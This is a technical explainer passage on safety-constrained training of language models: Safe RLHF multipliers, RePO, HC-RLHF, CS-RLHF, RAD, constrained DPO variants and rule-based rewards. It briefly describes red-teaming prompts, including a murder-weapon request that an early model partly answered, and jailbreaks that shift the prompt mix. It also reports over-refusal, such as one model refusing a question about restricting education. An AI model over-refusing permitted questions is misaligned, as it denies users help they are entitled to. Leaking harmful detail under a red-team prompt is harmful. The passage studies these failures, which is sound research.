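Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. The policy writes responses, and the reward and cost models score them. Dai and colleagues use PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. It yields one advantage for reward and another for cost, and each goes into its own loss. The two losses combine as

loss = (reward loss − λ · cost loss) / (1 + λ)

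Each loss is minus an average of the advantages, adjusted to prevent large changes in the policy. Minimising the combined loss therefore raises the reward and lowers the cost. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to one. At λ = 1, reward and cost each have a weight of 0.5, while at λ = 4 their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Without this division, a high λ would also make the updates larger.

After updating the policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

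ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C

where α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. The extra factor of λ comes from the chain rule, since the derivative of λ · J_C with respect to ln λ is λ · J_C.

In the second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues set the limit at −3 and α at 0.04. Suppose λ is 1 and the average cost is −1. The average cost is 2 points above the limit, so J_C is 2, and ln λ rises by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08. The new λ is e^0.08, or about 1.08, which raises the weight on cost from 50% to 52%. If the average cost were −3 instead, λ would stay at 1. At −4, J_C would be −1 and λ would fall to about 0.96.

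If the average cost stayed at −1, λ would reach about 4.0 after ten updates and 8.4 after twelve, because each increase in λ makes the next one larger. λ grows slowly when it is low. Starting from 0.1, it would take more than 60 updates to double with the same excess of 2 points. The algorithm could therefore be slow to respond if the policy became harmful again after a long period under the limit.

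The multiplier also responds late. Dai and colleagues estimate J_C from a moving average of recent costs, which lags behind the policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control engineering to explain a more basic delay. The usual update accumulates past violations, so λ keeps rising until the policy reaches the limit. λ is then at its highest, so the policy overshoots and its cost falls below the limit. As λ falls, the policy can drift back over the limit, and the cycle repeats.

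Stooke and colleagues reduced these oscillations by making λ respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. They tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated control tasks, rather than on language models. The rule in Safe RLHF also accumulates violations, though in ln λ rather than λ, so λ could well oscillate there too.

Huang and colleagues avoid the alternation. They sample responses from the reference model, score them once, and calculate λ from the closed-form solution. They then train the policy with that λ as a fixed weight. The developer still chooses the limit. Other papers have kept the original rule. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, applies it to models that take images as well as text.

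### Three rounds from Alpaca to Beaver

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it produced both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompts. They then ran the whole procedure three times, collecting new labels and training new reward and cost models each time, and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

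Crowdworkers found that the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% after the third round. People also compared the models' responses in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these differences correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

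People also found Beaver-v3 far more helpful, so the safety gain didn't come from a model that refuses without saying anything useful. The training as a whole clearly worked, but the multiplier was only one of many possible causes of the improvement, as the list of settings and data in the conference version by Dai and colleagues shows.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
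| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on imitating Alpaca's training examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety prompts still unsolved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled pairs with two safe responses | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Labelled pairs with two unsafe responses | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

Before the second and third rounds, researchers red-teamed the latest model and added the kinds of prompts that had succeeded to the training data. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, for example, Beaver-v1 said it couldn't answer but then discussed knives and guns while explaining why. Beaver-v3 refused without discussing them. Dai and colleagues credit the red-teaming with making the models more harmless, and it would probably do the same under a fixed weight.

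Although the KL penalty's coefficient stayed at 0.1, each round started with the latest model as the new reference model. This also let the final policy move much further from Alpaca-7B than a single round would have allowed.

To measure what the multiplier contributed, Dai and colleagues would have had to repeat all three rounds with a fixed weight, including new red-teaming and labels each time. That would have been slow and expensive. Each round needed about two weeks of annotation and one of quality control, and the project cost around $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for equipment.

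Some evidence suggests that the multiplier worked as intended in the third round. The model was already fairly safe by then, and training mainly made it more helpful while keeping most responses harmless. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the dynamic adjustment, which reduces the weight on safety once the policy meets the limit. However, they plot λ only for the first round, so readers can't check whether it fell in the third. The smaller number of unsolved safety prompts could also explain the shift towards helpfulness.

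People and GPT-4 disagreed about which quality improved more. In GPT-4's comparisons, Beaver-v3 gained 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness. In the human comparisons, its helpfulness gain was 126 points larger than its harmlessness gain. Dai and colleagues call the two evaluations almost consistent, which is fair for the direction of change, but the evaluations differ greatly on the balance between the two goals.

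The evaluation also gives little information about over-refusal. Two of its three prompt sources were questions written for the 14 harm categories and questions from red-teaming. In one published example, the user asks for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 listed some, which Dai and colleagues present as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 declined and argued against the idea. Many developers would want a model to answer that question, perhaps with counterarguments, and would see the refusal as a loss of helpfulness.

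### Against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with fixed weights in a separate experiment. They trained models on the reward R − ν · C, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

With ν at 0.01 or 0.5, training improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and with ν at 5, 10 or 100 it did the reverse. The middle weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF improved on both. Dai and colleagues conclude that a dynamic balance works better than a static one.

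That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the result of Huang and colleagues, since some fixed weight should produce the same policy as the limit if training succeeds completely. Perhaps the seven weights did not include it. In the example with replies A and B at β = 0.1, the policy almost always complies at weights of 0.01 and 0.5, complies half the time at a weight of 1, and almost always refuses at a weight of 2 or more. A weight of 1.03 gives the same 25% compliance as a limit of −1, but none of the seven weights does.

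The fixed-weight runs may also have had a weaker KL penalty relative to reward and cost. Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ, which keeps the total weight on reward and cost at one, but the formula R − ν · C has no such division. If Dai and colleagues used it as written, with the same β, the total weight at ν = 100 was 101, which is equivalent to keeping the total at one and making β about 100 times smaller. The poor results at high weights could then come partly from the policy moving too far from its reference model.

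The strength of the penalty in Safe RLHF itself is slightly unclear. In the preprint, Dai and colleagues put half of β into the reward and half into the cost, which gives an overall coefficient of β/2 after the division. In the conference version, they put all of β into each, which gives β. Both versions list β as 0.1.

GPT-4's instructions also make the comparison less clear, because the harmlessness score partly rewards helpfulness. The prompt for judging harmlessness instructs GPT-4 to give a higher score to a response that follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information. A safe response should also try to offer more helpful information. A model that refused everything in a single sentence would therefore get a lower harmlessness score, even though its responses were harmless. This probably lowered the scores of the models with high fixed weights most.

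The choice of checkpoint also affects the balance. Dai and colleagues saved models at several points in each run and picked one using a small human evaluation, along with reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. They did this for every method, which makes the comparison fairer. Human evaluators therefore helped decide the final balance, whether λ was fixed or changed during training.

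The comparison does support the more limited claim that weights spaced a factor of two or more apart are too coarse to find a good balance reliably, and that Safe RLHF found a better one without a search over weights. Adjusting λ during training may also help in ways that the theory of the best policy doesn't cover, for example by pushing hard for safety early and then letting helpfulness recover. Testing a finer set of fixed weights between 0.5 and 2, with the same total weight and several runs of each, would help separate these explanations.

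### Choosing the limit

With Safe RLHF, the developer doesn't have to choose λ but still has to choose the safety limit. Dai and colleagues lowered this limit from 0 to −3 between the first and second rounds. This substantially changed the intended balance, but the paper lists the change among the training settings without giving a reason.

With a limit of 0, the average response only has to sit on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on all three rounds split Alpaca-7B's responses almost evenly between safe and unsafe. If the first round's cost model gave similar scores, Alpaca-7B, the starting model, may have been close to the limit before training began. With a limit of −3, the average response must be clearly on the safe side.

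The number −3 may not have meant the same thing in both rounds that used it, because each round had its own cost model. When Dai and colleagues trained the cost models for the second and third rounds, they added a penalty on large scores, which tends to pull costs towards zero and make an average of −3 harder to reach. The boundary between safe and unsafe responses also became less reliable. The cost model's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third, perhaps because the later language models' failures were harder to spot.

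An average cost of −3 also doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harm. The average is −3 when every response has a cost of −3 and none is over the boundary, but also when 70% have a cost of −6 and 30% are over the boundary with a cost of 4. The average also depends on the prompts and the method used to generate responses. During training, Dai and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common than the model's own probabilities would, but they used greedy decoding for their plots of the finished models' costs. A developer who wants at most 2% of responses to be harmful therefore has to guess a limit, train the model, have people label its responses, and try another limit if the rate is wrong.

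## Does meeting an average safety limit make a model safe?

Suppose a model's responses have a cost of −5 on 90% of prompts and +10 on the other 10%. The average cost is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 10 = −3.5. This meets the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues set in their last two rounds, even though one response in ten is harmful.

Very safe responses offset the harmful ones in this example. Cost scores have no lower bound, so a refusal that scores −5 instead of −1 leaves room under the limit for a dangerous response to another prompt. An average limit also puts no extra pressure on training to fix the dangerous responses. Lowering the harmful tenth from 10 to 1 cuts the average by 0.9, but so does lowering the safe 90% from −5 to −6, which might take only firmer refusals. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier λ would fall here because the average is half a point under the limit.

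Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and show it happening in training. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer.

### Charging for each harmful response

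Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), maximises

E[R(y, x) − λ · max(C(y, x), 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A safe response now contributes zero to the penalty, however low its cost. In the opening example, the average of max(C, 0) is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and firmer refusals wouldn't reduce it.

In each training step, RePO trains the policy on helpfulness alone for sampled responses whose cost C is zero or less. For the others, it subtracts λ times the cost term from the helpfulness term and divides by 1 + λ. It then raises λ in proportion to the batch's average of max(C, 0), up to a cap, and never lowers it. Peng and colleagues don't treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier, because the theory behind multipliers usually requires some policy to do strictly better than the limit, and that may be impossible when the limit applies to every response.

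Because training can't rule out every harmful response, λ should reach its cap in a long enough run. From then on, it is a fixed weight that the developer chose. The division by 1 + λ also limits the effect of a high cap. Raising λ from 10 to 100 only raises the cost term's share of the update on unsafe responses from 91% to 99%.

Peng and colleagues scored their models with the same cost model they had used in training, and also asked GPT-4 which responses were safe.

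| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Imitation only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

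The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a real case of the opening example. Its average cost score is almost 7 points below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses score above zero. RePO did better on safety in both comparisons. It also slightly raised each starting model's helpfulness score, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

The comparison doesn't seem to isolate the effect of the max(C, 0) term, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. On Llama, RePO also reached a much lower average cost, and a stricter limit for Safe RLHF might have closed part of the gap. The Alpaca results are better evidence that the shape of the distribution changed, because the two averages are close and RePO still left fewer than half as many unsafe responses. But Peng and colleagues used a released Safe RLHF model there instead of training their own, so other settings may have differed. The GPT-4 column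 mostly covers a different set of prompts, so disagreement between the judges doesn't fully explain its lower figures.

### A confidence level for the average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* still limits the average but accounts for sampling error. A developer can measure the average only on a sample of prompts, so the true average may be above the limit even when the sample average is below it.

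The paper's method, HC-RLHF, holds some prompts back from training. It scores the trained model's responses to them and computes an upper bound on the average cost:

U = m + t · s / √n

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of held-back prompts, and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.28 for 90% confidence in a large sample). The algorithm returns the model if U is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise. To make a pass more likely, training applies the limit pessimistically, to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

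In the opening example, s is 4.5. With 100 held-back prompts, U is about −2.92, so the model fails a limit of −3. With 4,000 prompts, U is −3.41 and the model passes. The extra prompts make the developer more certain of the average, but one response in ten is still harmful.

The accompanying theorem bounds the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit by δ, a value the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples but could be a poor approximation if a few very rare responses have extreme costs. With δ at 0.1, *High-Confidence Safety Constraints* reports no failures in 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 straight successes would occur about 4% of the time, so the result supports the bound. However, every model passed the held-out test,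 so these trials don't show that the test can reject a model that exceeds the limit. In a separate comparison with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

A more serious difficulty is that HC-RLHF fitted its cost model to harmlessness comparisons alone, without the safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe in Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF can therefore give a statistically sound guarantee about a threshold that has no clear connection to harm.

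### A fixed penalty and a bounded score

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0)

where J_R is the average helpfulness score and J_C is the average cost minus the limit. The formula resembles RePO's, but it takes the maximum after averaging. In the opening example J_C is −0.5, so the penalty is zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each response.

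The advantage of this penalty is that λ only has to be large enough. For the earlier replies A, which complies, and B, which refuses, with β at 1, a limit of −1 on the average cost allows a compliance rate of 25%. The multiplier that produces this rate is 1.27.

| λ | Compliance with λ as an ordinary weight | Compliance with λ as a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.27 | 25% | 25% |
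| 2 | 1.8% | 25% |
| 5 | almost 0% | 25% |

An ordinary weight still penalizes cost after the policy has met the limit, but the fixed penalty doesn't. Pandit and colleagues prove a general version for the best possible policy. They state that if helpfulness scores lie between −R_max and R_max, setting λ to at least R_max/ε keeps the average cost no more than ε above the limit. A policy over the limit can be the best only if its extra helpfulness offsets the penalty, and that extra helpfulness is bounded. But two policies' average helpfulness can differ by as much as 2R_max, so the safe choice is a λ of at least 2R_max/ε.

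For training, they tried several values of λ and chose a moderate one to balance helpfulness and safety, so the developer is again tuning a trade-off weight by trial and error. The theorem covers that choice only if λ is large enough. A fixed λ can't oscillate, but the safety term still switches on and off as the measured average crosses the limit, so the policy could hover around the limit.

The change to the cost score may matter more than the penalty. Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe to output a score between 0 and 1. Because the score can't fall below 0, an extremely safe response can't offset a dangerous one. If the classifier gave every safe response 0 and every harmful response 1, the average would be the share of harmful responses, and a limit of 0.02 would mean that at most 2% were harmful. Real scores usually fall between 0 and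 1, so the average can differ from that share. If 90% of responses score 0.05 and 10% score 0.95, the average is 0.14.

Pandit and colleagues also checked both cost models against human experts on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 responses safe. The new classifier rated 786 safe, and the experts agreed with 714 of those ratings. The older model rejected at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to alarming words. For example, it rated a response unsafe for advising a novelist to call a locksmith. However, in the Alpaca comparison by Peng and colleagues, a Safe RLHF cost model accepted 90.6% of a Safe RLHF model's responses. The prompts differed, and the cut-offs may have too, but results this far apart make it hard to say what passing the cost model means.

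When people compared responses to 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF had a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. Since CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### Limiting the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the policy's full distribution of costs with the reference model's instead of using a single summary of the costs. Q(q) is the cost that a share q of a model's responses stays at or below, so the worst tenth of responses have costs at or above Q(0.9). Ideally, at every q, the policy's Q(q) would be no higher than the reference model's, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The policy would then exceed any given cost no more often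 than the reference model does. However, if the reference model is harmful 40% of the time, a policy that is also harmful 40% of the time can satisfy this condition.

RAD trains with a looser condition:

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The left-hand side adds up the improvements over the reference model and ignores any deterioration. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 on 90% of responses and 5 on the rest, and the policy's are −5 and +10, as in the opening example. The improvement of 5 points on 90% of responses contributes 4.5, while the worst tenth, where the cost rises from 5 to 10, contributes nothing. The policy therefore satisfies the condition for any κ up to 4.5, although its worst responses are worse than the reference model's. A limit on the average would at least have counted that deterioration. Chittepu and colleagues note that the sum doesn't certify dominance.

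A developer can correct for this by weighting the quantiles. If all the weight is on the worst tenth of responses, the policy in the example shows no improvement and fails for any positive κ. Chittepu and colleagues connect these weights to spectral risk measures, which financial analysts use to emphasise bad outcomes. One such measure, the average cost of the worst tenth, is 10 in the example, compared with −3.5 for all responses. The researchers suggest that a medical assistant might need heavier weight on the worst cases than a general one. The developer still has to choose the weights and κ.

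In the paper's experiments, RAD produced more harmless responses than Safe RLHF and was about as helpful. It was also more harmless on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data. This is evidence that the advantage extends to new prompts, but meeting the safety condition in training doesn't guarantee safe responses to them.

### What the guarantees are conditional on

A guarantee about cost covers only the harm that the cost model can detect. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the cost model misses one in five of them. Training could eliminate every harmful response it detects, bringing the measured rate to zero, and still leave 2% of responses harmful. The true rate could also rise during training, because a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe gets full credit for helpfulness. Testing on more held-out prompts wouldn't reveal the problem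 if the same cost model scored the responses.

The guarantee also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 1% of ordinary prompts and 50% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. If jailbreaks make up 2% of the test prompts, the overall rate is about 2%. If they make up 20% of prompts after deployment, the same model's rate is 10.8%. *High-Confidence Safety Constraints* states that its guarantee requires the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment, and warns that users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection. The distribution is unlikely to stay the same for a public chatbot, since people who want harmful answers will look for prompts that work.

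### Limits without reinforcement learning

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) was an early attempt to enforce a safety limit with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its method, constrained DPO, uses reward and cost models to relabel pairs of responses for a given λ, so that the response with the higher r − λc tends to be labelled as preferred. It then runs DPO on the new labels, measures the average cost, adjusts λ and repeats.

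*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this method with "explicit safety guarantees", but the published results show that the guarantee can be weak. Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best setting for a limit of 0. It gives an average cost of −0.58 with a spread of ±16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of responses exceed the limit. At λ = 1, the average cost is −9.47 with a spread of ±12.41, which would put about 22% of responses above the limit, but the average reward falls from 4.26 to 2.90. λ = 0.4 is better by the stated objective, although few developers would want to release the resulting model.

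SafeDPO trains without a multiplier or a separate cost model. According to *Suan* (2026), its data are preference pairs with a yes-or-no safety label on each response. When the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO reverses the pair, then trains with an added safety margin (*BSO*, 2026). In these pairs, the safe response is preferred however helpful the unsafe one is, so there is no exchange rate between helpfulness and safety to set. The margin is still a trade-off number, and *BSO* notes that it is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the safety objective.

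Reversing pairs doesn't help when both responses are unsafe. Unless the developer removes these pairs, the model learns from them to prefer the more helpful unsafe response. Such pairs were common in the first round of Safe RLHF.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, return to an explicit limit. They first train one model on helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. Write L_h(y) for the logarithm of that model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, and L(y) for the same quantity in the model they want to train. For the ideal policy at a given λ,

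c(A) − c(B) = (β/λ) · [(L_h(A) − L(A)) − (L_h(B) − L(B))]

They fit the right-hand side to harmlessness comparisons, so the helpfulness-trained model replaces a reward model. This resembles the rearrangement in MODPO. People then label a sample of the new model's responses as safe or unsafe. The algorithm uses these labels to estimate the average cost and update λ, then trains the model again.

### What a convergence proof shows

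Du and colleagues prove that their algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy and to meeting the limit, given enough data and rounds of training. The proof assumes that some policy does strictly better than the limit, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the comparisons cover the relevant responses well. One part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, each with its own training run.

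The proof assumes that training can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. Its error bound grows with the number of possible prompt–response pairs, which is enormous for a language model. So although the theorem shows that the method has the right objective, it doesn't give a useful estimate of the error for a real dataset. Du and colleagues leave policies with shared parameters, such as neural networks, to future work because the problem may not be convex for them.

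The theorem also applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not to the last one. Suppose λ oscillates, so that half of the policies always choose reply A and half always choose reply B. A randomly drawn policy complies half the time on average, which exactly meets a limit of 0 on the average cost. A developer who releases the last policy gets a model that either always complies or always refuses. Pandit and colleagues make the related criticism that the guarantees of multiplier methods hold only on average over training.

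In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. On TruthfulQA, their models had a better combination of reward and cost scores than those trained with the other methods they tested. On safety prompts, Beaver-v3, the final Safe RLHF model, did better than theirs, though it needs more memory to train. They also tried an adaptive version that starts from the λ = 2 model and updates λ with a Safe RLHF cost model. It improved on the fixed setting with less than an hour of extra training. The results are encouraging for the loss function, but runs with a fixed λ can't show whether the algorithm finds the right multiplier.

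### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

Finding the multiplier λ is the easier problem in theory. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply a safety limit while a model generates text. They prove that the ideal policy's average cost never rises as λ grows, so a binary search can find the λ that meets the limit by repeatedly testing the middle of a range and discarding the half that can't contain the answer.

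A small error in λ can still cause a large violation when β is low. For replies A and B at β = 0.1, setting λ 0.01 below its correct value raises the compliance rate from 25% to 33%. Without a KL penalty, even the correct λ leaves the mixture of A and B undetermined, as the weight of 0.5 did earlier.

Real training adds another gap because the policy lags behind changes in λ and may never reach the ideal policy for any value of λ. Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is often unstable and that constraints complicate it further. RePO avoids oscillation by never lowering λ, but an unusually harmful batch can then raise it permanently. Du and colleagues restrict λ to a fixed range, which keeps it from growing indefinitely but requires guessing how large it may need to be. Under any of these rules, the developer still needs to measure the final policy, since a stable λ doesn't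 prove that the policy meets the limit.

### Is a limit easier to defend than a weight?

A developer can state a limit as a claim about the finished model, which outsiders can test without knowing how training worked. Suppose the developer says that fewer than 2% of responses to a published set of prompts are harmful. If an auditor has people label 150 randomly chosen responses and they find none harmful, the auditor can reject a rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. A safety weight of 0.4 doesn't imply any particular rate of harmful responses, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores, β and the reference model. HC-RLHF also lets a developer report that training found no acceptable model, which outsiders might value.

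But most of these methods limit an average score from a cost model, not harmful responses themselves. An average cost of −3 means little to someone who doesn't have the cost model and the test prompts, and the opening example shows that a model most people would call unsafe can have that average, so a limit of this kind is hardly easier to defend than a weight.

A limit can also make a trade-off look like a fixed standard. The developer still has to explain why the limit is 2% and not 1%, and that depends partly on how much helpfulness the model would lose under the stricter limit. A limit still implies an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, but less openly than a weight does. That rate is the multiplier, which Chittepu and colleagues describe as a "shadow price" for harm. A critic may reasonably ask for the multiplier too, because it shows how much helpfulness the developer gave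 up for the last reduction in measured harm.

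## How do rule-based rewards turn a written policy into weights?

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an OpenAI method in which the developer specifies which answers are better than others, and a fitting procedure then finds weights that reproduce that order. Fixed weights and safety limits, by contrast, both require the developer to pick a number.

### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

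The method starts from a written content policy, which sorts users' requests into categories, and a written behaviour policy, which gives the right type of response for each category. In OpenAI's experiments, the content policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and the behaviour policy used three types of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges how the user feels and encourages them to seek help. The third type, compliance, is for all other requests, including those that only sound dangerous, such as a request to classify hateful text.

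The developer therefore settles much of the balance between helpfulness and safety in the written policy. For example, the model should refuse a request for a bomb recipe, however useful it might be to the person asking.

OpenAI then broke each type of response into propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false. It used 21 of them, such as "the answer contains a short apology" and "the answer criticises the user". A language model, called the grader, takes the request and the answer and judges whether each proposition is true. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a numerical feature between 0 and 1.

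Mu and colleagues found that language models judge narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy. They tested graders of different sizes on 518 answers they had labelled themselves. Averaged over the propositions, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%. They also used these answers to tune the graders' instructions, so accuracy on new answers may be lower.

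Five more features classify the answer, from "ideal" down to "contains disallowed content". The probability of each class is the product of the probabilities of the relevant propositions, rescaled. A request that calls for a hard refusal has 20 features in all.

### Fitting the weights

The rules enter training as a weighted sum, added to the score from a reward model that has learned only from comparisons of helpfulness:

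R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here φ₁ to φ_N are the features. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers with known qualities to each of about 6,700 prompts. If the request called for a refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a lecture, and an answer that gave the user the forbidden content. The policy determines how these answers should rank. For each pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, the hinge loss is

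loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero if a scores at least 1 point more than b, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Suppose a user asks for bomb-making instructions, and the helpfulness model gives 0 to a brief refusal, 0.5 to a preachy refusal and 2 to the instructions. One feature detects preaching, another detects disallowed content, and the grader makes no mistakes. For the brief refusal to beat the preachy one by at least a point, the weight on preaching must be −1.5 or lower. If it is −1.5, the weight on disallowed content must be −4 or lower for the preachy refusal to beat the instructions by at least a point. Weights of −1.5 and −4 can therefore be calculated from the desired ranking and margin instead of chosen by hand, and they give totals of 0, −1 and −2.

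If the helpfulness scores double, the smallest weights that satisfy the policy become −2 and −6, and the totals are again 0, −1 and −2. Because fitting adjusts the rule weights to the scale of the helpfulness scores, it avoids the units problem that affects weights set by hand.

Weights of −10 and −50 would also satisfy the policy and give zero loss. To choose among such solutions, Mu and colleagues penalized large weights, using the strongest penalty that didn't increase ranking errors on held-out answers.

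An ordering also leaves out how much better one answer is than another. The loss sets the same minimum gap of 1 between a brief refusal and a preachy one as between a preachy refusal and a bomb recipe. How strongly the policy favours the better answer still depends on β, so the developer sets the strength of the rules by choosing this margin and β.

Developers can test the reward before any reinforcement learning. With the largest grader, a flawed answer outscored the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for requests that deserved an answer. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5.2% and 32.7%. Grading errors can therefore distort the intended balance even when the weights are fitted perfectly.

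### The human evaluation

OpenAI compared three models of about GPT-4's size: one trained only on helpfulness data, one also trained on safety data labelled by people, and one trained with the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team judged the models' responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They decided that the models should answer 283 of the prompts and refuse 70.

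| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it makes its own trade-off by treating them as equally important. If a percentage point of unsafe answers is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a percentage point of needless refusals, the model trained on human data is better. Many developers would accept that ratio for requests for bomb recipes, but perhaps not for requests for rude jokes.

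The safety column also appears to count every answer, including answers to harmless requests, which are unlikely to be unsafe. In that case, a 2.7% failure rate means nine or ten unsafe answers. If all of them came from the 70 requests that called for a refusal, the rule-based model failed on about one in seven of those requests.

A larger test, using 790 unsafe requests from real ChatGPT conversations, gave a lower rate of disallowed content. OpenAI's own grader found such content in 4.0% of the rule-based model's answers and 0.2% of the human-data model's. Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier not used in the training, flagged 4.8% and 1.2%. The rule-based model was far safer than the helpfulness-only model, whose rate was 30.7% by OpenAI's grader, but it gave up some safety compared with the human-data model in exchange for fewer refusals.

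The rule-based model also benefited from imitating ideal synthetic answers before reinforcement learning began. In experiments with a smaller model, skipping this step lowered the share of safe requests it answered from 93.7% to 88.8%, while safety stayed about the same. The low rate of over-refusal is therefore partly due to the synthetic answers.

### Weights set by hand

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, again on the smaller model. They gave an ideal answer 1 point, an acceptable answer in imperfect style 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical answer −1/3, and an answer with disallowed content −1. In a second run, they multiplied these weights by ten. The table compares these runs with three others.

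| Reward on safety prompts | Safe | Answers safe requests | Correct refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, after imitation | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Fitted weights, no helpfulness score | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |

The safety and over-refusal headings seem to be swapped for these rows in the appendix that lists the results. The table here follows the paper's text, which describes the model with tenfold weights as about as safe as the one trained on human data and much less prone to over-refusal. The appendix's numbers match that description only if the two headings are switched.

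Making the weights ten times larger raised safety by 2.4 points and lowered the share of safe requests answered by 2.6 points, a drop small enough to be noise. The same change raised the score for correct refusal style by almost 65 points, a large effect that a developer tracking only the first two measures would miss.

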